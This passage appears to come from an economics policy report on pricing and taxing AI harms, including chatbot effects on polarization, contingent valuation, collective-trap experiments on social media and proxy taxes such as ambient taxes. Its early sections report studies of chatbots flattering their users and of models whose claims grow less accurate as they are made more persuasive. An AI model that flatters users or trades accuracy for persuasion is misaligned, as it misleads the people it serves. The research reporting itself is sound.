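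According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the third experiment tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. The one-sided facts shifted people's attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) points out that ordinary chatbots, without instructions to agree or disagree, had no effect on political attitudes in those experiments. In the paper's own experiment, 1,500 people made decisions in 30 areas, from investing to public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations.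 Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would drive these people apart.

The likely explanation is that even a flattering chatbot mentions things its user had not considered. When the researchers told it to flatter more, the two groups ended up about as far apart as people who had not used a chatbot. But most of the 30 decisions had little to do with party loyalty, and people may be less willing to change their minds about abortion than about a stock portfolio.

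*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about feminism, a divisive topic in Britain. Nearly every conversation was sycophantic, but sycophancy was not associated with how much people changed their minds. Even without instructions to take a side, the model moved opinion in a feminist direction. If chatbots lean the same way with everyone, they could shift a whole country's opinions without widening the distance between its parties. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports a similar argument by the *Financial Times*' data editor, that chatbots pull people towards mainstream and expert views.

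Chatbots that remember their users might behave differently from the ones in these experiments. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) describes a test with 160 ChatGPT users in the last days before November's midterm elections. ChatGPT answered the same political questions on each user's own account, with memory on and with memory off. With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. The chatbot almost never recommended a candidate (2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice), so the slant came mostly from what it emphasized. The project did not measure how the answers affected the people who read them.

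### Deliberate persuasion

The evidence that AI can change political opinions is strongest for models instructed to do so. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. In the main conditions, the model argued for a fixed position, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 shifted ratings by 11.8 points on average, in conversations that typically took about nine minutes. In a follow-up with an earlier group, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

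Telling a model to supply facts and evidence increased its persuasiveness most, raising the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Models have kept improving, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that they are now more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a model is less persuasive to people who think it is politically biased.

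Whether persuasion polarizes a country depends on who talks to which chatbot. Take the parties with averages of 30 and 70, and suppose that every conversation moves a person by 10 points:

| Who talks to which chatbot | Democrats | Republicans | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses one | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Everyone hears the Republican case | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Each party hears its own case | 20 | 80 | 60 |
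| Each party hears the other's case | 40 | 60 | 20 |

The same product, with the same power to persuade, could therefore raise polarization by half, cut it by half or leave it unchanged. A government taxing persuasive conversations would need to know which of these was happening.

Measuring the harm would also require knowing how many political conversations people had with AI. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites surveys in which the share of US adults who have used AI for election information ranges from 8% to 40%, depending on the question. Any count would miss conversations with privately run models, which can also be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small, freely downloadable model and used a second model, trained for the purpose, to select its most persuasive replies. This raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9.

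### Conversations that reduce hostility

Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, people rated their confidence in a conspiracy theory lower after talking to a chatbot than before. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to a human and others that they were talking to an AI. Knowing that it was an AI did not explain the effect and, if anything, seems to have weakened it.

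Beliefs about the other party are often wrong too. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had 500 Americans talk for ten minutes with a chatbot playing a typical supporter of the opposing party. The participants' ratings of that party rose by 4.3 degrees, and they became more accurate about what its supporters think. In another of the paper's studies, 67% of people who had talked to such a chatbot chose a conversation with a real opponent over three minutes of thinking about their own death, compared with 61% of the control group. But a week later, most of the added warmth had gone.

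Kim and colleagues found the largest drop in affective polarization, 5.3 degrees, when a chatbot presented itself as a supporter of the other party who agreed with the participant. The comparison group talked to a chatbot that presented itself as an agreeable member of their own party, so part of the difference could be a rise in polarization in that group. The effect had disappeared after a month.

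None of these chatbots resembles ordinary ones, which don't usually present themselves as Republicans. The best evidence on ordinary conversation comes from *DeliberationBench* (2026), which used questions from earlier deliberative polls, events where citizens discuss an issue with the help of briefing materials. The polls had brought Democrats' and Republicans' average opinions closer together, but conversations with language models on the same questions didn't change the gap.

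### Why experiments on individuals miss national effects

In each of these experiments, researchers changed the feed or chatbot for some people, left it unchanged for others, and compared the two groups. The comparison works if one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's answers, but in politics it usually does. Statisticians call this problem interference.

In 2010, researchers showed voting messages to randomly chosen Facebook users. The messages directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, and another 280,000 voted because of friends who had seen one, according to *Social influence and political mobilization*. A study that counted only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the total.

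Experiments could understate effects on hostility in the same way. Suppose a new feed cools its users' feelings toward the other party by 1 degree directly, and by another 2 degrees once their friends use it too and pass on what they see. An experiment that gives the feed to one person in a thousand will find an effect of about 1 degree, but a national launch would have an effect of 3 degrees. Interference can also make an experiment overstate an effect, for example if friends talk each other out of a chatbot's claims.

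Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, adds that institutions adapt to a technology once everybody uses it. If insults spread well on social media, a politician may start using them in speeches, where people without an account hear them too. An experiment's control group lives in the same changed society, so comparing it with the treatment group misses this effect.

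Taking people off a feed for six weeks may reveal little about what years of using it did to them. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, give the example of a language-learning app. Taking the app away from long-term users for a week would barely affect their fluency, but that wouldn't mean they had learned nothing from it.

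Studying the whole country instead avoids interference but brings back the baseline problem. Americans have liked the other party less and less for three decades, a trend that began long before chatbots. Elections, wars, prices and television also changed while people were adopting AI, and there is no United States without AI to compare against.

### How many people a study would need

A small effect on each person could matter nationally. Ratings of the other party had a standard deviation of about 20 degrees in one of Lira Luttges and colleagues' experiments, so an effect of 0.02 standard deviations would be 0.4 degrees. Both they and Piccardi and colleagues convert effects like this into years of change, and their conversions imply that American hostility toward the other party has risen by only about 0.5 to 0.7 degrees a year. If AI lowered these ratings by 0.4 degrees a year, it would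 account for more than half of a typical year's rise in hostility.

The rule of thumb of 16/d² people per group, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, is a rounded version of this formula:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For d = 0.02, n is 39,200, or 78,400 people in total.

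Researchers can reduce the number of people they need by asking the same question beforehand. If the earlier and later ratings have a correlation of 0.8, they need about 14,100 people per group. Dealing with interference raises the number again, because researchers then have to assign whole communities rather than individuals. Suppose they survey 100 people in each community, and 2% of the variation in ratings is between communities. Without the earlier ratings, they would need about 117,000 people per group, in about 1,170 communities.

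### What would count as good evidence

The most convincing study would introduce an AI product to whole communities in random order. For example, a developer could switch on a chatbot's memory in some towns a year before others, while independent researchers surveyed users and non-users in both groups of towns. Felton suggests such trials for access to generative AI, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that technology companies already use similar methods to test their own products.

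Such a trial would be persuasive if hostility had followed the same trend in the towns beforehand, if it rose more where more people used the feature, and if conversation records contained the slant thought to cause it. The trial would have to run for years and start with people who had never used the product. Researchers could then compare the feature's effect, in degrees per year, with the national trend.

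Even a town-level trial would miss anything that reaches every town at once, such as a change in how presidential candidates campaign. Measuring that would require comparing countries that adopted AI at different times, and there are too few countries for a precise estimate. Bak-Coleman and colleagues therefore recommend combining methods with different weaknesses. If a town-level trial, a comparison of countries and experiments on individuals all gave similar results, a flaw in any one of them could not easily explain the agreement. The evidence so far falls well short of this. It shows that AI can shift political feelings and opinions under particular conditions, but provides no estimate of the total effect across a country.

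### Is a change in opinion a harm?

Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm moved people who started using it towards conservative positions. People would disagree about whether this is damage or a correction, whereas with electricity or cancer they agree on which direction is worse. A Pigouvian tax of 20 per unit is based on the assumption that each unit causes outsiders a net loss of 20, but many outsiders would pay for more of this effect. Whether it was taxed or subsidized would depend on who was in government.

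Reducing polarization is not always clearly a benefit, although polarization looks more neutral because it favours no party. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot that posed as a member of the participant's own party and disagreed with them reduced affective polarization mainly by making people like their own party less. It is unclear why that should count as a benefit. Coldness towards a party may also be reasonable if its leaders excuse violence. In 1950, a committee of the American Political Science Association complained that the two main parties were too alike to give voters a real choice.

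One way around the disagreement is to judge how opinions change instead of where they end up. *DeliberationBench* does this by comparing a chatbot's effect on people's views with how views changed in deliberative polls, and finds that the two are correlated. This method still requires trusting whoever wrote the polls' briefing materials. Another possible test is accuracy, since more people would agree that persuading voters with false claims is harmful than that persuading them at all is harmful.

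### Free-speech limits

Even if a government settled the amount and the value of the harm, it would still face constitutional limits on charging for it. The closest American precedent is a fee much like a Pigouvian tax. Forsyth County, Georgia, charged groups up to $1,000 a day to hold a parade, based partly on the expected cost of policing it. In 1992, the Supreme Court struck the fee down by five votes to four because officials would have to estimate how angrily people would react to the message. A tax on polarization would also depend on how people react to what they read.

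The Supreme Court has also rejected special taxes on publishers. In 1983 it struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink, even though it found no sign that the state meant to censor anyone. In *Moody v. NetChoice* in 2024, it said that choosing and ordering posts is generally protected expression, and that a state may not override those choices to get a better balance of views. It left open whether this covers feeds that respond only to users' behavior. The law on chatbots is less clear. In *Garcia*, the judge declined in 2025 to decide at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech.

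Governments can punish fraud, defamation and incitement to immediate violence, but each requires a particular statement or act, so these laws don't cover a gradual change in how millions of people feel about their political opponents. European law allows more restrictions if they are necessary and proportionate, though European courts protect political speech more strongly than other speech. The European Union requires the largest platforms to assess their effects on civic discourse, without taxing or fining opinions.

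A general tax on AI services would probably survive in either place, because it would not depend on what a chatbot says. For the same reason, the tax would be the same for a conversation that reconciled two voters as for one that set them against each other.

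## Attempts to put a price on harms that have no market price

A healthy political climate and the ability to write an essay unaided have no market price because nobody sells them. Unspoiled coastlines aren't sold either, but economists have put money values on coastlines, rivers and rare animals for decades. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson, 2012) reports that there have been thousands of such studies in more than 130 countries, and that the US Environmental Protection Agency used the same approach to estimate the benefits of the Clean Water Act. If those values are sound, the lack of a market price is a poor reason to leave a harm untaxed.

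### Asking people what they would pay

Some damage from an oil spill is easy to value, such as fishermen's lost catch, which has a market price, and hotels' lost bookings. But people who will never visit a coast may still care that it exists. Economists call this passive-use value, and they can't infer it from what people buy.

Contingent valuation uses a survey to estimate how much people would pay to avoid a harm that has no market price. Researchers usually describe a possible government program and what it would protect, then ask people whether they would vote for it if it raised their taxes by a certain amount. The amount varies from person to person, and the median willingness to pay is the amount at which half of people would vote yes.

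After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, the state funded a study by a team that included the economists Richard Carson and Michael Hanemann. Their 39-page questionnaire, accompanied by maps and photographs, described a plan to prevent another such spill, partly by having tugs escort tankers. The team estimated that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill, or roughly $30 per household. A separate estimate of the lost recreation in Prince William Sound was only $4 million.

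Alaska showed Exxon the results, and Exxon settled for about $3 billion, including about $2 billion that it spent on cleanup and restoration. The match between the settlement and the estimate is weak evidence that the estimate was right, because the settlement also reflected legal risks, such as whether shipping law capped Exxon's liability.

Exxon-sponsored research concluded that contingent valuation was unreliable. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write the rules on damages for oil spills, asked a panel led by two Nobel laureates to decide whether it was. In the *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) concluded that a well-conducted study could give a court a starting point for assessing damages, including lost passive-use value.

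The panel attached strict conditions, which Carson, Hanemann and colleagues describe as an extensive set of guidelines in *Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation*. Researchers should interview people in person, ask for a yes-or-no vote at a stated cost, and remind people that the money would come out of their own budget. They should also check that people will pay more to prevent more damage. In theory, researchers should ask how much compensation people would accept for a past spill. The panel preferred to ask how much they would pay to prevent a future one, because people tend to name unrealistically large sums when asked about compensation.

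### The bird problem

People in one study said how much they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. Some were told that this would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average amount was about the same in all three groups.

One bird is therefore worth about 100 times as much in the first group as in the third, and a regulator charging a company for each dead bird could justify either figure. Arrow and colleagues expected people to offer less for each additional bird, but found it hard to explain why they would offer nothing for the last 198,000. They also noted that the study may have been flawed, because respondents were told that 2,000 birds were "much less than 1%" of the population and that 200,000 were about 2%, and may have thought of both as very few.

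People may also have been expressing general support for wildlife instead of valuing a particular number of birds. A survey about AI could easily have the same problem. Someone who would pay $30 to make Americans feel 1 degree warmer towards the other party might offer the same $30 for 5 degrees.

Another weakness is that people promise more than they pay. The panel cites a Norwegian study in which people said they would pay significantly more to join an environmental organization than they paid when they got the chance. In Montana, more people offered money to help protect two rivers when the contribution was hypothetical than when it was real, although those who gave real money gave about as much as others had promised.

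Diamond and Hausman, in *Contingent Valuation* (1994), proposed a further check: what people will pay for one program, plus what they will pay for a second once they have the first, should equal what they will pay for both together. They knew of no survey that had passed this test. By 2012, Hausman considered the method hopeless. He argues in *Contingent Valuation* (2012) that many respondents have no stable preferences and invent their answers on the spot, and he would give such studies "zero weight in public decision-making".

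Defenders reply that many of the odd results come from bad surveys. Hanemann objected that the researchers in the bird study had recruited people in shopping malls, whereas the Exxon Valdez study used careful interviews. Carson argues that a good survey works like an advisory referendum, in which people have a reason to answer honestly as long as they think the government might act on the result. He also argues that some apparent inconsistencies are normal economic behavior. Someone who has just agreed to pay for one program has less money left for the next, so the order of the questions should affect the answers. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) argue in *From Hopeless to Curious?* that Hausman was wrong to treat the debate as over, though they don't claim that the defenders have won.

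In the worked example from the first section, a tax based on an overestimate is still better than no tax as long as the estimate is less than double the true damage. The errors in the Norwegian and Montana studies may be small enough for a regulator to correct, but an overestimate anywhere near the hundredfold range in the bird study would make a tax based on the survey worse than no tax.

A survey about AI would also need to describe the harm. Arrow and colleagues give the example of a chemical leak into a river, where people can't sensibly say what they would pay to prevent it until they know how long the chemical will last and what it will kill. Similarly, researchers who wanted to value lost writing skills would have to tell people how much skill the typical user will lose, and nobody knows. Contingent valuation can put a money value on a given amount of harm, but researchers have to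 measure the amount some other way.

### Restoring what was lost

Making the responsible company replace a damaged resource avoids the need to decide what it is worth. US law already requires the government to spend any damages it wins for harm to natural resources on restoring them or acquiring similar ones. Hausman recommends habitat equivalency analysis, in which officials work out how much restoration would make up for the loss.

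Suppose a spill destroys 100 acres of marsh, which provide nothing for three years and then recover fully. The public has lost 300 acre-years of marsh. A company could create new marsh that works half as well as the original and lasts 30 years, so each new acre would provide 15 acre-years. Replacing the loss would take 20 acres. If the new marsh starts working only when the old one has recovered, and officials discount later years at 3%, it would take about 32 acres. The company pays to create them, so nobody has to put a price on the lost marsh or its wildlife.

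This approach might suit lost skills. The hospital in the earlier example could pay for its doctors to practice without AI until their unassisted detection rate returned to its old level, instead of estimating the cost of missed growths. It would still need to know that AI had caused the fall before it could bill the software company.

Restoration can also cost much more than the lost resource was worth. Paying experts $20 per answer to write 500,000 missing Stack Overflow answers a year would cost $10 million annually, and many of those answers might repeat ones already on the site. To estimate the cost of reversing polarization, people would first have to agree on what to restore.

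### Fixed schedules

A government can also publish a list of payments by type of harm. US law gives injured federal workers 75 weeks of benefits for a lost thumb and 312 for a lost arm. Washington State charges for oil spills by the gallon, at rates that depend on the type of oil and where it spills. The economist Jack Knetsch and two colleagues suggested in 1998 that officials could build such lists by asking people which of two losses is worse, since people may be able to rank harms they can't price.

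A schedule of fixed payments spares courts from valuing every case and lets companies know in advance what a harm will cost them. For AI, it might set one payment for leaking a home address and a larger one for leaking a medical record. But a schedule only works for harms with a recognizable event, such as a leak or the loss of a thumb. A gradual loss of skill would qualify only if people took tests before and after using AI, and a slow change in political feeling would not qualify.

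### Paying students to leave TikTok and Instagram

Researchers can measure digital products in a different way, by paying people to stop using them. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. The experiment measured how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, first if they quit alone and then if other students quit too.

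1. Leaving alone. Users chose between keeping their account and leaving for various sums, while everyone else stayed. A computer would then draw an offer. Users who had asked for less than the offer could receive the full offer and leave, and those who had asked for more would keep their account. Asking for more than they really needed could therefore only lose them a deal they would have liked.
2. Leaving when others might leave. Users made the same choice after hearing that the researchers would also offer money to all the other participating students at their university.
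3. Leaving together. Students chose whether all participating students at their university, including themselves, should leave. They could ask for money to accept this or give up money to make it happen.

Students who didn't use the app answered only the last question, about everybody else leaving. The averages were:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users, leaving alone | Need $55 | Need $47 |
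| Users, when others are also asked to leave | Need $39 | Need $37 |
| Users, leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Non-users, if all users leave | Would pay $65 | Would pay $39 |

If a student's well-being in a world without TikTok is set at zero, her well-being as a user is −$24, because the average user would pay $24 for everybody to leave. Leaving alone would cost her another $55, so the harm she would suffer as a non-user surrounded by users is $79. The same calculation for Instagram gives $53.

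Much of what she gets for her $55 is an escape from a harm that TikTok itself creates, but an ordinary valuation study would include only the first question and count the $55 as a benefit of TikTok. In *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying among users who wished the app would go away. It was the main reason for 40% of them on TikTok and 76% on Instagram.

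In answer to the second question, users still wanted $39 to leave TikTok when others were also being asked to leave, although they would have paid for everybody to leave together. The researchers suggest that students may enjoy being among the few who still have access. If so, an agreement by everyone to quit would not be enough, because each student would want to go back.

Students put a large positive value on keeping navigation apps, even when they considered everyone losing them. This supports the interpretation, because the method doesn't automatically produce negative values.

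The dollar figures are less certain than the direction of the effect. The researchers told students that everyone would leave together only if the study recruited two-thirds of a university. It never did, so nobody observed what happens when a campus quits. Students in the Instagram experiment put the chance of a collective exit at 45% on average. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the apps more. The median Instagram user would have needed to be paid about $10 to accept a collective exit, so the average of −$6 depends on a minority who strongly favored one. The Instagram sample also included only 25 non-users.

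Users offered more money to get rid of TikTok than to get rid of Instagram, but when simply asked whether they would prefer a world without the app, 57% of Instagram users said yes, compared with 33% of TikTok users.

### What a similar experiment could show about AI

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues took the first step for AI assistants in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026). They asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum between $1 and $500. The average value was $124.50 in March 2026, up from $98 in July 2025. The median was only about $11, so a minority of heavy users account for most of the total. The choices were hypothetical, and each person considered giving up AI alone. If some people use AI mainly to keep up with others, part of the $124.50 could reflect the disadvantage of giving it up while others keep it, as with the $55 for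 TikTok.

In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked 1,992 parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. Parents offered about $11 more, an increase of over 60%, if 80% of other teenagers used AI than if only 20% did. Follow-up experiments suggested that parents did not see wider use as a sign of quality, so the likely reason is fear of falling behind.

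Some parents also read about the Turkish trial in which students who had practiced with GPT-4 did worse on a later exam without it. Reading about it made them much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills but hardly changed what they would pay. It did raise the share who would prefer a world where no students could use AI, from 44% to 57%. But the parents gave up nothing by stating this preference, and the experiment didn't ask them to put a sum on it. Nobody appears to have run the full collective experiment on AI assistants, in which users say what they would pay or accept for everyone to give up the assistants together.

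A university could ask students how much they would need to be paid to give up AI for a term on their own, and then how much they would pay or accept for everyone in their year to give it up. The difference would measure the pressure that other students' use puts on them, for example through grades or competition for jobs. That pressure would be an externality that the studies of skills and shared knowledge have not measured.

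But the experiment would miss any harm that students don't notice. A student who doesn't know that her writing is getting worse won't ask for less money to give up her chatbot. Researchers could show her test results first, if they had them. She also has no reason to count what strangers lose when she stops posting answers online. A term without AI might not bring back a skill that took years to fade. She might even value a chatbot more if it polarizes her by agreeing with her.

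The result can't be used directly to set a tax, because the experiment compares everyone using a product with nobody using it, while a Pigouvian tax depends on the harm from one more user. The hundredth student to adopt AI might put much more pressure on the rest than the first did.

### Harms that should not have a price

A different objection is that some harms should have no price even if economists could calculate one. Faivre and Cen argue that a price lets firms buy the right to invade privacy or discriminate, and that for some victims the loss is so much larger than any feasible payment that a tax would trivialize it.

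The best-known evidence that a price can backfire comes from day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten centers where some parents picked up their children late. After four weeks, six of the centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late. Lateness roughly doubled at those centers but not at the other four. When the centers dropped the fine about three months later, lateness stayed high.

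"A Fine Is a Price" reported that parents picked up their children late more often after daycares in Israel began fining them for it. The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine made them see the teacher's time as something they could buy. A fine of $100 would probably have worked, so the study is mainly a warning about small fines. It is also unclear how well the finding applies to companies, which may feel less guilt than parents do. But a fee could still weaken employees' objections to a harmful product, since managers could answer that the company had already paid for the damage.

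The usual reply to objections against pricing a harm is that refusing to price it often means pricing it at zero. Carson points out that officials implicitly value an effect at nothing when they leave it out of a cost–benefit analysis. When they ban an activity whatever its benefits, they implicitly treat the harm as infinitely large. A ban makes sense for discrimination in hiring, which the law can forbid and courts can order a company to stop. Few legislatures would ban adults from using chatbots just because their writing might get worse, so declining to price that loss usually means charging nothing for it.

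Diamond and Hausman would reply that a legislature can take a harm seriously without a survey. In their view, Congress has to be relied on either way, with or without a contingent valuation survey. Lawmakers could vote for a $5 levy on each AI subscription. They would still be valuing the harm, but they would have to defend the figure as their own judgment.

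## Using a measurable substitute for the harm

A $5 levy on AI subscriptions would tax something the government can count, in the hope that harm rises with the number of subscriptions. That number would be a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of a harm that is hard to measure. Economists worked out much of the theory behind such charges for farm runoff, where officials can see that a river is polluted but can't tell which fields the pollution came from.

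### Fertilizer in a river

An inspector can meter the waste that a factory discharges through a pipe. Fertilizer is harder to measure because it washes off fields along what Shortle (2017), in *Policy Reforms Needed for Better Water Quality and Lower Pollution Control Costs*, calls "diffuse and often complex pathways". The amount that reaches the river depends on the rain, the slope and the soil as well as on the farmer.

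One answer is to tax the fertilizer, since shops already record what they sell. But the tax is the same for a kilogram spread on flat land miles from any water, which may do no harm, as for a kilogram spread on a riverbank before a storm, which may wash straight in. The tax also gives farmers no reason to plant a strip of grass that would catch the runoff. *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson, 1985) makes a similar objection to taxing soil loss, because the land that erodes fastest does not necessarily pollute most.

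In a 1988 journal article, Segerson proposed her own solution, which became known as the ambient tax. It charges every possible contributor according to the total pollution in the river, so officials only have to measure that total.

### An ambient tax on three farms

Suppose three farms each release 10 kilograms of phosphorus a day, and each kilogram does $12 of damage. The cost of cutting another kilogram starts near zero and rises with each kilogram already cut, by $2 for farm A, $3 for farm B and $4 for farm C. Each farm should cut until that cost reaches $12, which happens after 6 kilograms for A, 4 for B and 3 for C.

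| Farm | Best cut (kg) | Still released (kg) | Tax on its own release | Ambient tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | $48 | $204 |
| B | 4 | 6 | $72 | $204 |
| C | 3 | 7 | $84 | $204 |
| Total | 13 | 17 | $204 | $612 |

Under the ambient tax, each farm pays $12 for every kilogram of phosphorus in the river, whoever released it. If farm A cuts one more kilogram, the total falls by one and A's bill falls by $12, just as it would under a tax on A's own release. Phosphorus from B and C raises A's bill, but A can't control it. Farm A therefore cuts 6 kilograms under either tax.

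The three farms pay a total of $612 for $204 of damage, because each one pays for all of it. Splitting the bill three ways would look fairer but would weaken the incentive to cut. Each farm would save only $4 per kilogram it cut, so the three would cut about 4.3 kilograms instead of 13.

Segerson's scheme keeps the full incentive but charges farms only for the difference between total pollution and a target. With a target of 17 kilograms, the farms pay nothing when they do what they should. If a storm raises the total to 20, each pays $36. If a dry spell lowers it to 14, each receives $36, so the government pays $108 in total for an improvement worth $36. A fixed penalty for exceeding the target would avoid these payouts, but the government could set it correctly only if it knew what cutting pollution costs each farm.

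The tax also depends on the farms acting separately. If they agreed to minimize their combined bill, each kilogram would cost the group $36, and they would cut their total release to 1 kilogram, far below the best level of 17. Officials could correct this by dividing the rate by three, but only if they knew that the farms were cooperating.

### The ambient tax in the laboratory and in Florida

Laboratory experiments on ambient taxes have produced mixed results. In *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*, Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2008) found that participants came close to the best level of pollution when they couldn't communicate, but polluted much less than that when they could. Vossler, Suter and Poe (2013) tested a regulator who starts with incomplete information and adjusts the tax rate over time, and participants met the pollution standard on average.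 Some unattractive outcomes in a comparison of similar and differing firms led Suter, Vossler and Poe (2009), in *Ambient-Based Pollution Mechanisms*, to call for theories that take more account of strategy and social preferences.

The best-known real case is a tax on farms upstream of the Florida Everglades. *The polluter pays principle and Everglades restoration* classifies it as a type of ambient tax. The statute, as EPA (2020) reproduces it, set the rate at $35 an acre from 2006 to 2013. Every acre's tax fell by 65 cents for each percentage point beyond 25% that the farms together cut their phosphorus, down to a minimum of $24.89. A joint cut of 41% was enough to reach the minimum.

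Each farm had little incentive to cut its phosphorus. The area has about 460,000 acres in production, so a typical 1,000-acre farm that eliminated its phosphorus would lower the total by about 0.2 percentage points and its own tax by about $140. A proper ambient tax would have charged the farm for the full damage from its phosphorus. Farms could also bank unused credits. By 2013, according to the same evaluation, they had banked enough to keep the tax at its minimum for at least another decade, even if they stopped cutting phosphorus.

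*Compelling collective action* (Yoder, 2019) reports that the farms still cut their phosphorus by an average of 55% from the baseline over 22 years and met their joint target every year. The South Florida Water Management District (2026) reports a 65% cut for the latest year. But the law also required every farm to adopt practices that reduce runoff, so the tax probably caused little of the reduction.

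Most farms improved, according to Yoder, but some did poorly and faced no individual penalty because the group met its target. "The bad neighbors are counting on the good neighbors," a critic told WLRN (2016). Officials could have judged farms individually, since much of the area's water leaves through pumps where officials take samples. The joint target was a concession to the farmers' representatives.

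Beating the target has not finished the cleanup either. The water next passes through artificial wetlands that remove more phosphorus, but only one of the five wetlands met its long-term limit between 2021 and 2025, according to Inside Climate News' *Pollution Persists in the Florida Everglades Despite 40-Year Restoration Effort, Report Says*.

### How good does a proxy have to be?

*The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2020) presents a simple way to grade a proxy. The method fits the straight line that best predicts each product's harm from the proxy. The line's R-squared is the share of the variation in harm that the proxy accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Under certain conditions, it is also the share of the possible welfare gain that a tax on the proxy captures.

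Suppose the three markets from earlier in this report are for a translation tool, a tutor and an essay writer. Two of them do no damage, and the third does 60 per unit. If weekly hours of use are the proxy for damage, the best linear formula for the tax is 10 times the hours, minus 10. As before, the loss in each market is half the square of the error in the tax.

| Service | Weekly hours | True damage | Loss under a uniform tax of 20 | Tax based on hours | Loss under that tax |
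|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation tool | 1 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Tutor | 4 | 0 | 200 | 30 | 450 |
| Essay writer | 4 | 60 | 800 | 30 | 450 |
| Total | | | 1,200 | | 900 |

A tax on hours of use correctly spares the translation tool but treats the tutor and the essay writer the same. The R-squared is 0.25, and the tax recovers the same share, 25%, of what a perfect tax would recover (300 of 1,200).

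R-squared measures a proxy against a uniform tax on every unit, set at the average harm. A proxy with an R-squared of zero is therefore no better than the uniform tax, but it may still be much better than no tax. With no tax, the loss is 1,800, and the tax on hours recovers half of it.

The 2018 version of the paper applies the method to cars. US fuel-economy rules in effect tax a car on the fuel it burns per mile, but its lifetime emissions also depend on how many miles it lasts. The R-squared between fuel burned per mile and lifetime emissions is 0.29, and the paper concludes that the rules capture only about a quarter to a third of the gain from a policy that also accounted for how long cars last. Other proxies do far better, such as an older, less accurate fuel test that still captured more than 95% of the gain from using the newer one.

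The result is exact only if the harm per unit stays the same whatever the tax, demand is a straight line over the relevant range, and the errors in the tax are unrelated to how strongly buyers respond to price. The errors for close substitutes must also be no more alike than those for other products. That last condition could easily fail for AI. Someone who stops using one AI essay writer will probably try another, and a tax on hours is too low for both. In that case, the R-squared understates how well the proxy works. The first condition fails if the harm has a tipping point, as in the knowledge-collapse model, because the harm per unit then changes with the tax.

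Calculating an R-squared requires measuring the harm itself, though only in a sample. For lost skills, tests taken without AI, like those Fan proposes, could show which features of AI products predict the scores. The government could then tax those features for everyone. Nobody has done this yet, so the R-squared of every AI proxy is unknown.

### Candidates for an AI tax

The method also treats the proxy as a fixed feature of each product. But a company will try to lower whatever the government taxes, which helps only if the harm falls too.

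A tax on tokens could fall more heavily on a tutor than on a chatbot that just gives answers. A developer could also easily reduce its tax by making its replies shorter, or by changing how its software divides text so that each token covers more letters. Faivre and Cen add that a token tax would not cover the training of new models and could push companies to run their own.

A tax on computing power would cover training as well as use, and computing power tracks electricity demand fairly closely. More efficient chips and models would lower both the tax owed and the electricity used. They would not reduce the harm to a student's writing or to a voter's opinion of the other party, and a small model can be highly persuasive. Companies could also move the computing abroad. Faivre and Cen warn that if the tax applies only above a certain model size, developers will build models just below it.

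Hours of use can be a poor guide to lost practice. A tax on hours would have been about the same for both versions of GPT-4 in the Turkish trial, although only the ordinary one measurably lowered exam scores. A company could also lower its tax by having its AI give answers quickly.

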